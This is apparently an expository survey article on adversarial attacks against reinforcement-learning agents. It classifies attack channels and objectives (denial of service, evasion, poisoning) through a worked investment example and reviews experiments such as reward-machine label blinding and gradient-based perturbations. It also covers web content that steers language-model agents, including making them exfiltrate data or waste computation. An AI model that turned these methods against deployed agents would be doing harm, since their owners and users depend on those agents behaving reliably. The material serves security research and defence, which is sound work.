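# Denial of service, evasion and poisoning as attack objectives against reinforcement-learning agents

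## Reinforcement-learning agents and how an attacker can reach them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robots, self-driving cars, trading systems, power-grid controllers and, in recent years, language models that carry out tasks on a computer. An attacker may want the agent to perform badly in any way, to follow a particular course of action, or to learn a whole way of behaving that the attacker chose. These three aims can be called denial of service, evasion and poisoning, but the terms have other meanings in computer security generally. There, denial of service makes a system unavailable to its users, evasion manipulates a trained system's inputs to cause errors, whether or not the attacker chose those errors, and poisoning is any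 tampering with training, even if the attacker only wants worse performance. For any of the three aims, the attacker needs a point of entry, and the possible ones depend on how the agent works.

### How an agent learns and acts

At every step the environment is in some state, which is the full situation the agent faces. The agent rarely sees all of it. It receives an observation, such as a camera image or a table of prices, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) use in their survey of attacks, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

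The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Some policies always give the same action for the same observation, and others give each action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

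For example, suppose an agent invests 100 units each period in one of three assets, A, B or C, whose expected gains per period are 5, 3 and 1. The state is the condition of the market, the observation is whatever price data reaches the agent, the action is a purchase, and the reward is the gain. After training, the agent buys A.

It does so because of its action values, or Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With γ = 0.9, always buying A gives a return of 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50. Buying B once and then A gives 3 + 45 = 48, and buying C once and then A gives 46. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value therefore buys A every time.

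An agent has to learn its Q-values. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent acts, sees the reward, and moves its old estimate towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value it expects in the next state. It must also explore, which means trying actions that do not look best. Without exploration, an investment agent that began with every estimate at zero and bought B first would record a gain, rank B above the two assets it had not tried, and might never try A. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the Q-values or the policy directly. One widely used design, the deep Q-network, stores its past steps (what it observed, what it did, what reward it received, and what it observed next) in a replay memory and trains on random samples of them.

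Experience changes the policy during training. In deployment the policy usually stays fixed, though some systems keep learning. This matters for security because a deployed agent with a fixed policy no longer uses the reward. Schott and colleagues note that the reward function has a role only in training. An attacker who falsifies the investment agent's reported gains after training will confuse its owner, but the agent will keep buying A.

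### Five channels of attack

*The Faults in Our π*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) sets out an early threat model for deep reinforcement learning. It lists five parts an attacker might reach and what the attacker could do at each. Most of the paper's examples concern a self-driving car; the last column below applies the same list to the investment agent.

| Channel | Example from Behzadan and Munir | In the investment illustration |
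|---|---|---|
| Environment | An attacker rearranges obstacles on a road and so shapes the car's path | The attacker trades heavily enough to move the real prices |
| Sensors | A laser blinds the car's cameras at chosen moments | The attacker forges the price feed |
| Reward signal | The reward depends on the distance to the destination by GPS, and the attacker fakes the GPS signal | The attacker forges the reported gains |
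| Stored experience | The attacker gets into the replay memory during or between training sessions | The attacker edits the record of past purchases |
| Actuators | The attacker interferes with the output, so that the agent performs an action it did not choose | The attacker swaps an order for A with an order for C |

Only the obstacle example is based on their own experiment. The others are plausible scenarios that show where access would matter, but not how easily an attacker could get it.

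The first two channels can look the same to the agent, since both change what it observes, but a forged price feed doesn't change the market itself. Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects the rest of an episode only if it leads the agent to a different action, whereas a change in how the environment responds affects everything after it. The investment agent therefore loses nothing to a forged price that still leaves A ranked first. Schott and colleagues class tampering with actions as a change in how the environment responds, because the agent's choices no longer have their usual effects.

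*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) models an attack on the actuator channel as a bounded change to the action. The agent chooses aₜ, the environment receives aₜ + δₜ, and no component of δₜ may exceed a bound ε. This model suits continuous actions such as a steering angle or a motor torque. It fits the investment agent less well, because its purchases are discrete and A cannot be changed slightly.

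Actuator tampering during training reduces the agent's immediate reward and corrupts its stored experience. If the attacker changes an order for A into an order for C, the agent gains 1 instead of 5, and its memory wrongly records that A earned 1. That false record remains after the trade is over. Tampering with reward signals or replay memories, by contrast, is useful to an attacker only while the victim, the agent under attack, is still learning.

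Other surveys divide the targets differently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual targets as the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. It has no separate category for stored experience, but its policy category includes attackers who can directly alter the network's structure or parameters.

### How a small change reverses a decision

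Most of the research has focused on the sensor channel, and much of it studies perturbations, which are changes the attacker makes to the victim's observations, usually under a size limit. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value depends only on the order of the values, so when the top two are close, a small perturbation can change which action it picks.

Suppose the investment agent's network also takes in a market indicator that normally reads 0.50. The indicator is unrelated to the gains, but the trained network's estimates depend on it. Each 0.01 drop in the indicator lowers the Q-value of A by 0.4 and raises that of B by 0.4. At 0.50, the values are 50 for A and 48 for B. If an attacker forges a reading of 0.47, the values become 48.8 for A and 49.2 for B, so the agent buys B. A would still have gained 5, so each forged reading reduces the agent's gain by 2 units on average.

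In this example, the decision changes once the shift exceeds 0.025, which is the gap of 2 between the Q-values divided by the rate of 80 at which the gap closes. A decision is therefore easier to reverse when the gap is small or the response is steep. An attack on a real network can work even if the network doesn't respond steeply to any one input, because the attacker can shift many inputs at once. With a hundred such indicators, each having a hundredth of the effect, shifting all of them by 0.03 would cause the same reversal. An image has even more inputs, because each of its thousands of pixels can be shifted. The simplest technique for finding the right shifts, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the slope of the network's output with respect to every input and moves each input one small step in the harmful direction.

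Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same idea geometrically. The observations within the attacker's limit form a small region around the true one, and the network maps that region to a set of possible Q-values. With two actions, that set is a patch on a plane whose axes are the two Q-values. If the patch crosses the diagonal, where the two values are equal, some permitted perturbation changes the decision. In their example, the attacker shifts the apparent position of a moving obstacle, and a robot heads for a space that looks empty but is not.

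Researchers use different limits to define a small change, and a guarantee under one limit need not hold under another. Everett and colleagues allow a separate limit for each component of the observation, since an observation may mix positions, angles and torques on quite different scales. Behzadan and Munir consider limiting how many pixels the attacker changes per step and how often the attacker may act. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a single budget for the whole episode, which an attacker could spread over many steps or concentrate on a few.

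### White-box, gray-box and black-box attackers

An attacker needs the network itself to compute the slopes in the example above. Researchers therefore sort attacks by what the attacker knows, usually with three terms from general machine-learning security. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines them as follows.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, its architecture (the layout of the network) and its training settings. This is a strong assumption, which NIST says is made mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters (the learned numbers inside the network), or have the whole model but not its training data.

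A white-box attacker targeting the investment agent could work out that a reading of 0.47 is enough. A gray-box attacker might know that a deep Q-network reads that indicator, but not how strongly the network responds to it. A black-box attacker would see only the purchases and perhaps the prices.

Behzadan and Munir distinguish an attacker's knowledge of a reinforcement-learning agent from knowledge of how its environment behaves. In their example, an attacker who understands the dynamics of the video game Pong and sees every move the agent makes can predict future states and plan a series of perturbations around them. If the attacker's view of those moves is noisy or incomplete, such planning may be impossible, however well the attacker knows the game. An attack's white-box or black-box label does not show whether the attacker can plan this way. How much of either kind of knowledge attacks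 need in practice is a separate question.

### Agents built on language models

The policy may also be a language model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast what they call agentic reinforcement learning with the older practice of training chatbots on human preferences. In the older setting, an episode is a single step in which the model receives a prompt, writes a reply and gets a score for it. In the agentic setting, the model acts over many steps and sees only part of its surroundings. Its actions include ordinary text and commands that call a tool or change something outside the model. It receives the main reward when the task is complete, and sometimes smaller rewards for progress.

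In the web-shopping task in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the agent observes the current web page and the user's instruction, and acts by issuing short text commands to search or to click a button such as "buy now". *SENTINEL* (2026) lists other applications, including agents that use computational tools and agents that operate graphical interfaces.

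The same five channels exist for agents that read web pages, but the sensor channel is much more open to attackers. A shopping agent reads pages that strangers wrote, so an attacker may reach its observations by publishing something, whereas a car observes the road through its own cameras. The idea of a perturbation applies less neatly to text, because text is made of separate words, and a word can't be changed by one per cent as a pixel can.

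### What changes when decisions come in sequence

Much of this work began with image classifiers, and an agent's network is vulnerable to the same attacks. Everett and colleagues note that a classifier's mistake does immediate harm but does not influence the next input, whereas an agent's action changes the state and therefore its later observations and rewards. Mistakes also vary in severity. Classifier training usually penalises all wrong labels equally, but a car that hits a pedestrian has made a worse mistake than one that brakes too early.

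Errors can therefore compound. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in the return they can guarantee under attack to errors that accumulate step by step. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even without an attacker, two runs that started 0.0001 units apart drifted far apart under a trained policy for balancing a pole or making a simulated figure walk. An attacker can exploit this sensitivity, but the result is limited evidence that small errors reduce rewards, because runs can diverge while staying in a region where rewards are high. The investment illustration leaves out compounding. The agent has 100 units to invest each period whatever it did before, so one bad purchase costs 2 or 4 units and doesn't affect later periods.

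Rewards may also come late. Behzadan and Munir observe that a chess player may get no reward for any move until the game is over. An operator can measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its answers with the correct labels, but often has nothing to compare a single mid-game move with. Wu and colleagues add that an attack may need several steps to take effect, which makes it harder for the attacker to design and for others to evaluate.

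Exploration can make tampering harder to detect. A standard defence against tampering with a classifier's training data is to look for a shift in the distribution of the examples. According to Behzadan and Munir, this does not transfer well to reinforcement learning, because an exploring agent shifts the distribution of its own training data as it learns. Many agents also keep some randomness after training, so an odd action may not be a sign of an attack.

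Suppose the investment agent picks an asset at random in one period out of ten. Over 100 periods it will buy B or C about seven times without any attack, and anything from four to nine times would be unremarkable. Two extra purchases of C, caused by a forged price, would not stand out. If the agent instead always chose the asset with the highest Q-value, and that asset was always A, a single purchase of C would be reason enough to investigate.

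## Three attack objectives and how they differ from attack methods

An attack objective is the outcome an attacker wants, regardless of the method used to achieve it. The division into denial of service, evasion and poisoning follows Lorenzo Nodari's 2023 master's thesis in computer engineering, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*. The thesis studies agents whose rewards come from a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task, but its account of attack objectives does not depend on that design. Nodari presents the three as a selection from many possible objectives.

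### Nodari's division and its claims

The thesis uses the example of portfolio management, where an agent decides how much money to put into each investment. A denial-of-service attacker, perhaps a business rival, wants the agent to invest badly in any way. An evasion attacker wants the agent to make specific investments that benefit the attacker. Nodari uses the term because these attacks let the attacker "evade" the agent's decision-making logic. A poisoning attacker wants the agent to learn a particular policy, such as one that keeps investing in companies the attacker controls, however poor they are as assets.

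Nodari also compares the three:

- Denial of service usually takes no highly specialised knowledge or technique, and it fits the widest range of practical situations.
- Evasion typically takes some knowledge of the victim's model or, failing that, a way to extract a copy of it.
- Evasion generally lets the attacker pursue subtler aims, which makes it harder to detect.
- Poisoning suits an attacker who needs consistent behaviour more than subtlety.

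These claims still need to be tested. Nodari supports these comparisons only with argument, while explaining why the thesis concentrates on denial of service, the only one of the three objectives in its experiments.

### The objectives as formulas

Schott and colleagues give formulas for the first two objectives. Write τ for a trajectory, the sequence of states, observations and actions in an episode, and R(τ) for the victim's return. E stands for the average over the trajectories that the victim's policy produces under attack. A denial-of-service attacker chooses, among the attacks within reach, the one that gives

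minimum E[R(τ)].

An evasion attacker has a separate payoff, R′(τ), and chooses the attack that gives

maximum E[R′(τ)], while the victim's policy stays fixed.

The payoff R′ can reward any outcome the attacker likes. Schott and colleagues give the example of a vehicle crash.

If R′ is the negative of the victim's return, the second formula becomes the first, so denial of service is mathematically a special case. Evasion differs in having a payoff that singles out some course of action, which makes the victim's loss a side effect that may be zero. For example, if two assets were equally good and the attacker profited from sales of one, steering the agent towards it would not reduce the agent's return. Schott and colleagues write that the general goal of any adversarial attack is to reduce the agent's performance, which is therefore too strong for evasion.

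Many attacks use a short-term substitute for these formulas. Schott and colleagues describe attackers who maximize the difference between the victim's action probabilities with and without the attack, or who bring those probabilities as close as possible to a chosen target. Changing an agent's actions in this way is an imperfect means of making it fail, because the measure can ignore what the actions are worth. In the investment illustration, a switch from A to B could score as highly as a switch from A to C, although the second costs the agent twice as much.

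For poisoning, a precise definition comes from Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. Their victim learns from a fixed batch of recorded steps. It uses the records to estimate the rewards and how the states follow one another, and then computes the best policy for that estimated world. The attacker can change the recorded rewards from r to r′ before learning starts. Writing π† for the target policy, the attacker's problem is to

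minimise ‖r′ − r‖, on condition that π† is the only optimal policy for a victim that learns from r′.

The double bars denote the size of the change, measured however the attacker chooses, for example by adding up all the changes or taking the largest one. The problem has one optimisation inside another because the condition contains the victim's search for the best policy. To exclude near-ties, Ma and colleagues require the target action's Q-value to exceed that of every other action by a margin ε in every state.

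The first two formulas optimize the result within the attacker's limits, while the third fixes the result and minimizes the effort needed to achieve it. This is a difference of presentation, since an evasion attacker could also minimize the effort needed to cause one particular purchase.

### Three attacks on the investment agent

Without an attack, the investment agent always buys A, which gains 5, compared with 3 for B and 1 for C. Its discounted return is 50.

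A denial-of-service attacker pushes the agent to buy C, the worst purchase available. The agent loses 4 in each period of the attack, and its return falls to 10 if the attack never stops.

Suppose an evasion attacker owns some of B and needs a buyer on one particular day. The attacker's payoff is 1 if the agent buys B that day and 0 otherwise. The agent loses 2 once, so its return falls to 48 if that day is the first period. Making the agent choose C instead would lower its return further, but the attacker's payoff would be 0.

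A poisoning attacker wants the agent to learn to buy B every time. Once it does, the agent loses 2 in every period, its return falls to 30, and the losses continue after the attacker leaves. After three periods it has lost 6, more than it would have lost from a single forced purchase of C. The harm from an attack therefore depends on how long its effect lasts as well as on its objective.

The definition from Ma and colleagues also determines how much this poisoning attacker must change the data. Suppose the training batch holds one record for each asset, with gains of 5, 3 and 1, and the margin ε is 0.1. B's recorded gain must then exceed A's by 0.1. The attacker can lower A's to 3.95 and raise B's to 4.05, or leave B's alone and lower A's to 2.9. The changes total 2.1 in both cases, but the largest single change is 1.05 in the first and 2.1 in the second. An attacker who worries that a check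 will flag unusual records would prefer the first.

### Objective, timing, channel and technique

An attacker who has chosen an objective still has to decide when to attack, through which channel and with what technique. For example, an attacker whose objective is denial of service could make the investment agent fail by forging the price feed after training, swapping the agent's orders on their way to the market, or falsifying the recorded gains while the agent is still learning.

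One technique can also serve several objectives. A forged market indicator of 0.47 instead of 0.50 made the agent buy B instead of A. An evasion attacker who wants the agent to buy B would send that reading. A denial-of-service attacker who cannot shift the indicator by more than 0.03 would send it too, because B is then the worst purchase they can cause. An observer who saw only the forged reading and the purchase could not tell which objective the attacker had.

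The fast gradient sign method is just as flexible. As Schott and colleagues present it, the attacker computes a gradient with respect to either the correct answer, to push the decision away from it, or a target answer, to push the decision towards it. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) also notes that the method works for both targeted and indiscriminate attacks.

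That paper also covers two objectives pursued through one channel. According to Behzadan and Munir, the victim is an agent that protects a computer network by isolating or reconnecting machines and by moving a critical server. The attacker can make the agent's detector report healthy machines as compromised, or the reverse, up to a limit at each step. The attacker wants the agent to miss its best action in the indiscriminate version and to take one specific action in the targeted version.

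Surveys differ in how clearly they separate these questions. Wu and colleagues classify attacks only by target, so their categories don't specify the attacker's aim. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on systems with several learning agents, classifies attacks separately by route, the attacker's information and objective. However, its category of reward-based objectives includes both lowering the victim's rewards and raising the attacker's own, so it groups denial of service with some evasion.

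The three objectives themselves combine two questions: whether the attacker wants any particular behaviour, and whether the victim's policy changes.

| What the attacker wants | Policy stays the same | Policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance, whatever the agent does instead | Denial of service after training: forged prices push the agent to C | Denial of service through training: falsified records leave the agent with a policy that earns less |
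| Particular behaviour | Evasion: a forged price makes the agent buy B once | Poisoning: falsified records teach the agent to buy B every time |

Denial of service takes up a whole row because its definition doesn't specify how the performance falls. In the second row, evasion and poisoning may produce the same behavior. An attacker who forged the price feed in every period could make the agent buy B every time without changing its policy. The agent would return to A as soon as the forgeries stopped, whereas a poisoned agent would keep buying B even with a genuine price feed.

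### Other meanings of evasion and poisoning

In most of the literature, "evasion" and "poisoning" refer to when an attack happens. The words come from work on classifiers such as spam filters. A spammer evades a trained filter by disguising a message to get past it, and poisons a filter by corrupting the examples it learns from. Behzadan and Munir also use the words this way, whatever result the attacker wants.

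Behzadan and Munir describe the attacker's aim in terms of three standard computer security properties, which they define for reinforcement learning. Confidentiality means keeping the agent's reward function, training method and policy secret from adversaries. Integrity is the agent's ability to learn and carry out policies as its designer intended. Availability is the agent's ability to train or act when needed. An attacker can violate it by stopping training from converging or preventing the agent from responding to changes in its environment.

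NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), uses a similar trio, with privacy in place of confidentiality. It lists poisoning under both availability and integrity. Availability poisoning degrades a model indiscriminately on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it on inputs that contain a trigger (a signal the attacker chose). Both count as integrity violations. The taxonomy lists evasion only under integrity, but it includes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong output. An untargeted attack on a deployed reinforcement-learning agent would usually be closer to denial of service as Nodari defines it.

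A third scheme comes from *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021), which categorised more than 50 papers on attacks and defences so that designers could match defences to threats. The survey lists the attackers' goals individually: bring about a chosen state, minimise the return, teach the agent a target policy, teach it a policy that applies only in certain states, plant a backdoor, or steal the model. It then sorts them by the kind of violation and by whether the attacker needs to change training data. Minimising the return appears twice, as an integrity violation after training and as an availability violation during it.

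The table below applies each set of definitions to the investment agent.

| Attack | Behzadan and Munir | Vassilev and colleagues | Demontis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged prices push the agent to C | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| Falsified records leave it with a generally bad policy | Integrity, or availability if training never converges | Availability | Availability |
| A forged price makes it buy B once | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
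| Falsified records teach it to buy B every time | Integrity | Integrity by definition, although every decision changes | Availability |

The entries for Vassilev and colleagues require some interpretation because most of their definitions concern classifiers, but "availability" is clearly a poor equivalent for denial of service. An agent that promptly buys C whenever it has money to invest is still available in Behzadan and Munir's sense, even though C is a bad choice.

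The papers disagree about the last row. Behzadan and Munir treat learning an incorrect policy as a loss of integrity. Demontis and colleagues reserve integrity violations for attacks that leave normal operation intact, such as one that makes a car steer the wrong way in a single curve. If an agent has learned some other task, they count this as a loss of availability because the agent no longer does the job its owner built it for. They classify attacks by what the owner loses, while Nodari classifies them by what the attacker wants. A reader who sees the word "poisoning" in a paper therefore has to check whether the attacker wanted a specific policy or just a bad one.

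### Can an attacker poison a trained agent?

If poisoning means making the victim learn a policy, poisoning a trained agent sounds contradictory. Ma and colleagues contrast poisoning with an attack on an agent that plays Pong under a fixed policy π. An attacker who alters pixels may make the agent move down instead of up, but the agent is still applying π to the false image.

An attacker can poison a deployed agent if its owner retrains it. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a car maker could deploy a sufficiently mature driving policy and update it regularly, as manufacturers already do with their software. An attacker who corrupts data from the road might then influence the next version without altering the current one. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same vulnerability in a related kind of system, detectors of attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors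 on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later overlooks a real attack.

Other agents never stop learning. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) analyse an attacker who changes the rewards, or the way the environment responds, while the agent learns from them. Such an agent may never settle on one policy, so the attacker cannot wait for it to output π†. They instead count mismatches, the steps on which the agent's action differs from the one π† prescribes. The attack succeeds if the share of steps that are mismatches tends to zero as the number of steps grows. For example, 100 mismatches in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million would fit this pattern, since the share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent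 even though the total rises. The attacker's cost is also averaged over time, because the tampering takes place alongside the learning.

In the remaining case, the attacker influenced the policy before the agent was fully trained, and the owner then deployed it. Here, "poisoned trained agent" describes the agent's condition. Nodari considers access during training very difficult to get because organisations usually train agents in isolated environments behind firewalls and other defences, but adds that this depends heavily on the organisation.

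An attacker with direct access to a trained network could also overwrite its parameters to install a new policy. Vassilev and colleagues class control over a model's parameters as model poisoning. But the victim learns nothing in such an attack, so it is not poisoning when poisoning is defined as a learning outcome, even though the result may be identical.

### What the division leaves out

None of the three objectives covers theft. Someone who watches the investment agent's purchases and trains a copy of it has taken something valuable, but the agent still buys A and gains 5. Demontis and colleagues list model stealing as a separate goal that requires the attacker only to monitor the agent. Nodari instead lists model extraction under the attacker's capabilities, as an example of what someone with read-only access can do. A stolen copy can also help with another attack because, as Behzadan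 and Munir note, knowledge of an agent's internals allows more precise attacks later. They also consider the theft a loss of property in itself. Vassilev and colleagues add attacks that reveal information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record.

The gap matters more for agents built on language models, which often handle private data. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found 79 papers on threats that state an attack objective, many of them more than one. The most common objective was inducing an unauthorised action, at 65.8 per cent of these papers, which corresponds fairly well to evasion. Data exfiltration, or getting data out of a system without permission, came second at 46.8 per cent. Some exfiltration also fits the evasion formula. If an attacker tricks an agent into emailing a confidential file, sending the email is the chosen course of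 action and R′ rewards it. But the formula doesn't cover an attacker who only infers information from the agent's ordinary answers, because the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

Another omission is harm that does not show up in the return. Some agents have to keep a separate safety cost low while they collect reward. A robot, for example, might earn reward for speed and incur cost for coming too close to people. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies attacks on teams of such agents, in which the attacker perturbs what some of them observe. It judges an attack by how far the safety cost rises and how well the reward holds up, since an unchanged reward makes the attack stealthier. Under the formula for denial of service, an attack that left the reward intact would count as a complete failure. The formula covers such attacks only if "performance"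 includes every requirement the owner has set, and the return often measures just one of them.

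## Denial of service: making the agent fail

### Deciding badly and failing to decide

An agent can fail by making bad decisions or by not making decisions in time. Nodari uses "denial of service" for the first kind of failure, in which the agent's owner loses the income that would have repaid the cost of training and running it. In general computer security, the term refers to the second kind, for example when someone blocks a camera, delays a price feed or keeps a processor busy with other work. The loss of availability that Behzadan and Munir describe is also of the second kind. Most of the experiments concern bad decisions, though the researchers usually describe this as minimising the victim's reward rather than as denial of service.

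In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the environment waits for the agent's next action, so a decision cannot be late. Markets and traffic keep changing while the agent decides, and the harm from a missing decision depends on what happens by default. If the investment agent's price feed fails and its 100 units stay uninvested, it earns nothing in that period, which costs it 5. An attacker who pushes it to buy C costs it only 4. For a car that stops safely when its cameras fail, disabling the cameras is probably less harmful than misdirecting the car, since stopping only causes a delay and bad steering may cause a crash.

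Nodari expects denial of service to be the most widely applicable objective because almost any business that relies on an agent could have an unscrupulous rival who gains when the agent malfunctions. Only some tasks give an outsider a reason to want one particular action from the agent. Someone might also want to disable a vehicle, or to disable an agent that defends a computer network before breaking into that network. These motives are plausible, but they are not evidence that such attacks have happened. The experiments below took place in video games, grid worlds and simulators, so they show what an attacker could do to a trained agent, but not how often anyone tries.

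### Random noise

The simplest attack adds random noise to the victim's observations. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested it on simulated walking robots that they had trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method. They shifted every component of the observation by a random amount within a small limit and averaged the return over 50 episodes. The return fell from 4,620 to 4,480 for Walker2d, a two-legged figure, and from 3,168 to 2,915 for the one-legged Hopper. It rose from 5,271 to 5,648 for a humanoid figure, a change well within that figure's normal variation.

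Random noise did more harm in the follow-up work, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The Walker2d agent's score fell from 4,472 to 3,007 and the Hopper agent's from 3,167 to 2,101, a loss of about a third each. The noise limits were the same as in the earlier work, and the Hopper agents in the two papers performed equally well without noise. One test is therefore a poor guide to how much damage random noise can do.

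### Blinding an agent that uses a reward machine

Nodari's experiments apply noise to a different input. A reward machine tracks the agent's progress through a few states connected by arrows. At every step, a program called the labelling function outputs labels for the events that matter, such as "the agent has pressed the button". A label can move the machine to its next state, and the policy takes that state as an input alongside the current observation. The state still matters after training because it serves as the agent's memory.

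In the simplest example, an agent must press a button in one room and then eat a cookie that appears in another. If the label for the button press never arrives, the machine stays in its first state and the agent carries on as if there were no cookie. Nodari calls the removal of labels a blinding attack. The attacker has to intercept the labels between the labelling function and the agent, which could be feasible if, for example, they come from an image-recognition program on a separate server.

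Nodari tested three small worlds, all with the same map of three rooms joined by a hallway. The agent sees only the room it is in, and one move in ten has a random result.

- In Cookie World, the agent presses a button in one room, and a cookie appears at random in one of the other two. The agent has to find it and eat it.
- In Keys World, two locked doors stand between the agent and its goal. Two keys lie in the other rooms, at random, and the agent can carry only one at a time.
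- In Symbol World, the agent reads an instruction that names one of three symbols and says whether to collect it in the north room, the south room or either. Collecting a wrong symbol ends the episode with a reward of −1.

Nodari trained 20 agents for each world, ten of them with reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. Each test ran for 1,000 episodes per agent, and an agent failed an episode if it did not finish within 500 steps. Without an attack, the tested agents always succeeded, taking an average of 36 steps in Cookie World, 65 in Keys World and 19 in Symbol World.

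But nine of the ten agents trained without shaping in Keys World never reached this stage. Most had learned to walk into a wall and rely on a random move to free them. Nodari discarded all nine, so all the results for unshaped agents in Keys World come from one agent.

The first two attacks need no knowledge of the agent. In random blinding, the attacker intercepts each set of labels and, with a fixed probability, removes some or all of them. In the second, which Nodari calls hallucination, the attacker replaces the set with a random one. The table shows how often the agents failed when the attacker altered half of the label sets.

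| World | Labels removed, no shaping | Labels removed, with shaping | Labels replaced, no shaping | Labels replaced, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 12% | 12% | 55% | 51% |
| Keys World | 59% (one agent) | 64% | 81% (one agent) | 79% |
| Symbol World | 0% | 0.01% | 7% | 7% |

False labels did more harm than missing ones in every world, though the results differed greatly between worlds. In Symbol World, the machine makes only one important move, when the agent reads its instruction. If that label is missing, the agent can usually pick it up a step or two later. A false label does harm only if it looks like a valid instruction and arrives before the real one. The agent then walks to the wrong symbol, and later noise makes no difference. The rewards support this explanation. Running out of time earns 0, but failures under false labels had an average reward of exactly −1,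 so the agent walked to the wrong symbol in all of them.

The ten shaped agents in Keys World failed about as often as the single unshaped one, which makes the 59 and 81 per cent figures more credible than results from one agent would normally be. The most striking result in the thesis lacks this support. It comes from an attack in which the attacker also sees the current state of the reward machine and hides a label only when it would trigger one chosen move. Hiding just the first run of such labels made the unshaped Keys World agent fail in 66 per cent of episodes while altering 0.19 per cent of the labels, or about one label in an episode that runs to the 500-step limit.

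Shaped agents failed about 4 per cent of the time under the same strategy. The unshaped agent came from a batch in which nine out of ten agents performed badly without any attack, so its extreme sensitivity may result from poor training rather than a general weakness of reward machines.

The other two worlds show that hiding a single event is not enough if the agent can repeat it or the attacker picks the wrong one. In Cookie World, the attacker hid the label for the button press. Hiding only its first run caused no failures, because the agent could go back and press the button again. Hiding it every time made every episode fail, but required a tampering rate of 73 per cent. (Nodari also combines failure and tampering in a single Impact Score, which depends on an assumption about detection.) In Symbol World, the attack never made more than about 12 per cent of episodes fail, because the attacker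 had to pick one of nine possible instructions to hide and the agent received a different one in eight episodes out of nine.

### Slowing and trapping an agent

In some of the same experiments, agents finished late or got stuck, which comes closer to the second sense of denial of service. When the attacker removed labels from half of the sets, the unshaped Keys World agent needed an average of 110 steps to finish the episodes in which it succeeded, compared with 65 without an attack. The shaped agents needed 96. This delay lowers the discounted return but not the success rate. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value Nodari used in training, a reward that arrives 45 steps late counts for less than a hundredth as much.

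A different blinding attack trapped agents by hiding a single label. The attacker first watched the labels without interfering, then chose a target, preferring labels that appear in many episodes, then early ones, then rare ones. This procedure always picked a label that only tells the agent which empty room it is in. When the attacker hid every instance, the unshaped Keys World agent failed in all 1,000 episodes. The tampering rate was 100 per cent, from which Nodari infers that the agent never left the hallway where it started. Unshaped agents failed in 80 per cent of episodes in Cookie World and 70 per cent in Symbol World, again with very high tampering rates. Shaping reduced the failure rate to 21 per cent in Cookie World and 47 per cent in Symbol World, but only to 95 per cent in Keys World.

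A trapped agent of this kind still chooses an action at every step, but to its owner it has stopped working, and the episode ends only when it reaches the step limit. The two senses of denial of service therefore overlap in any task with a deadline.

An attacker has more scope to delay agents built on language models. A deep Q-network does the same amount of computation at every step, whatever it observes, but a language model may write a long chain of reasoning before it acts, and its own output determines when it stops. Someone who controls a web page that the agent reads could try to make it reason for longer, or send it back and forth between pages. If the agent still completed the task correctly, the harm would be the user's wait and the owner's computing bill. A reward based only on task completion would not reflect this harm unless the owner also discounted late rewards, penalized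 the agent for computation or limited its steps. A step limit caps the spending, but it also makes the agent fail tasks it would have completed slowly, which may be what the attacker wanted.

### Perturbing every observation

An attacker who knows the network can replace random noise with a calculated perturbation. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method at every step to agents playing four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. If x is the image, the perturbation is

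η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Here ε is the size of each pixel's shift, and ∇ₓJ is the slope of the error J. In image classification, J measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. A game has no correct label for each frame, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim plays well and treated its preferred action as correct. For deep Q-networks, they also had to convert the Q-values into probabilities. Otherwise the gradient would be zero almost everywhere, because the chosen action stays the same until another action's Q-value overtakes it.

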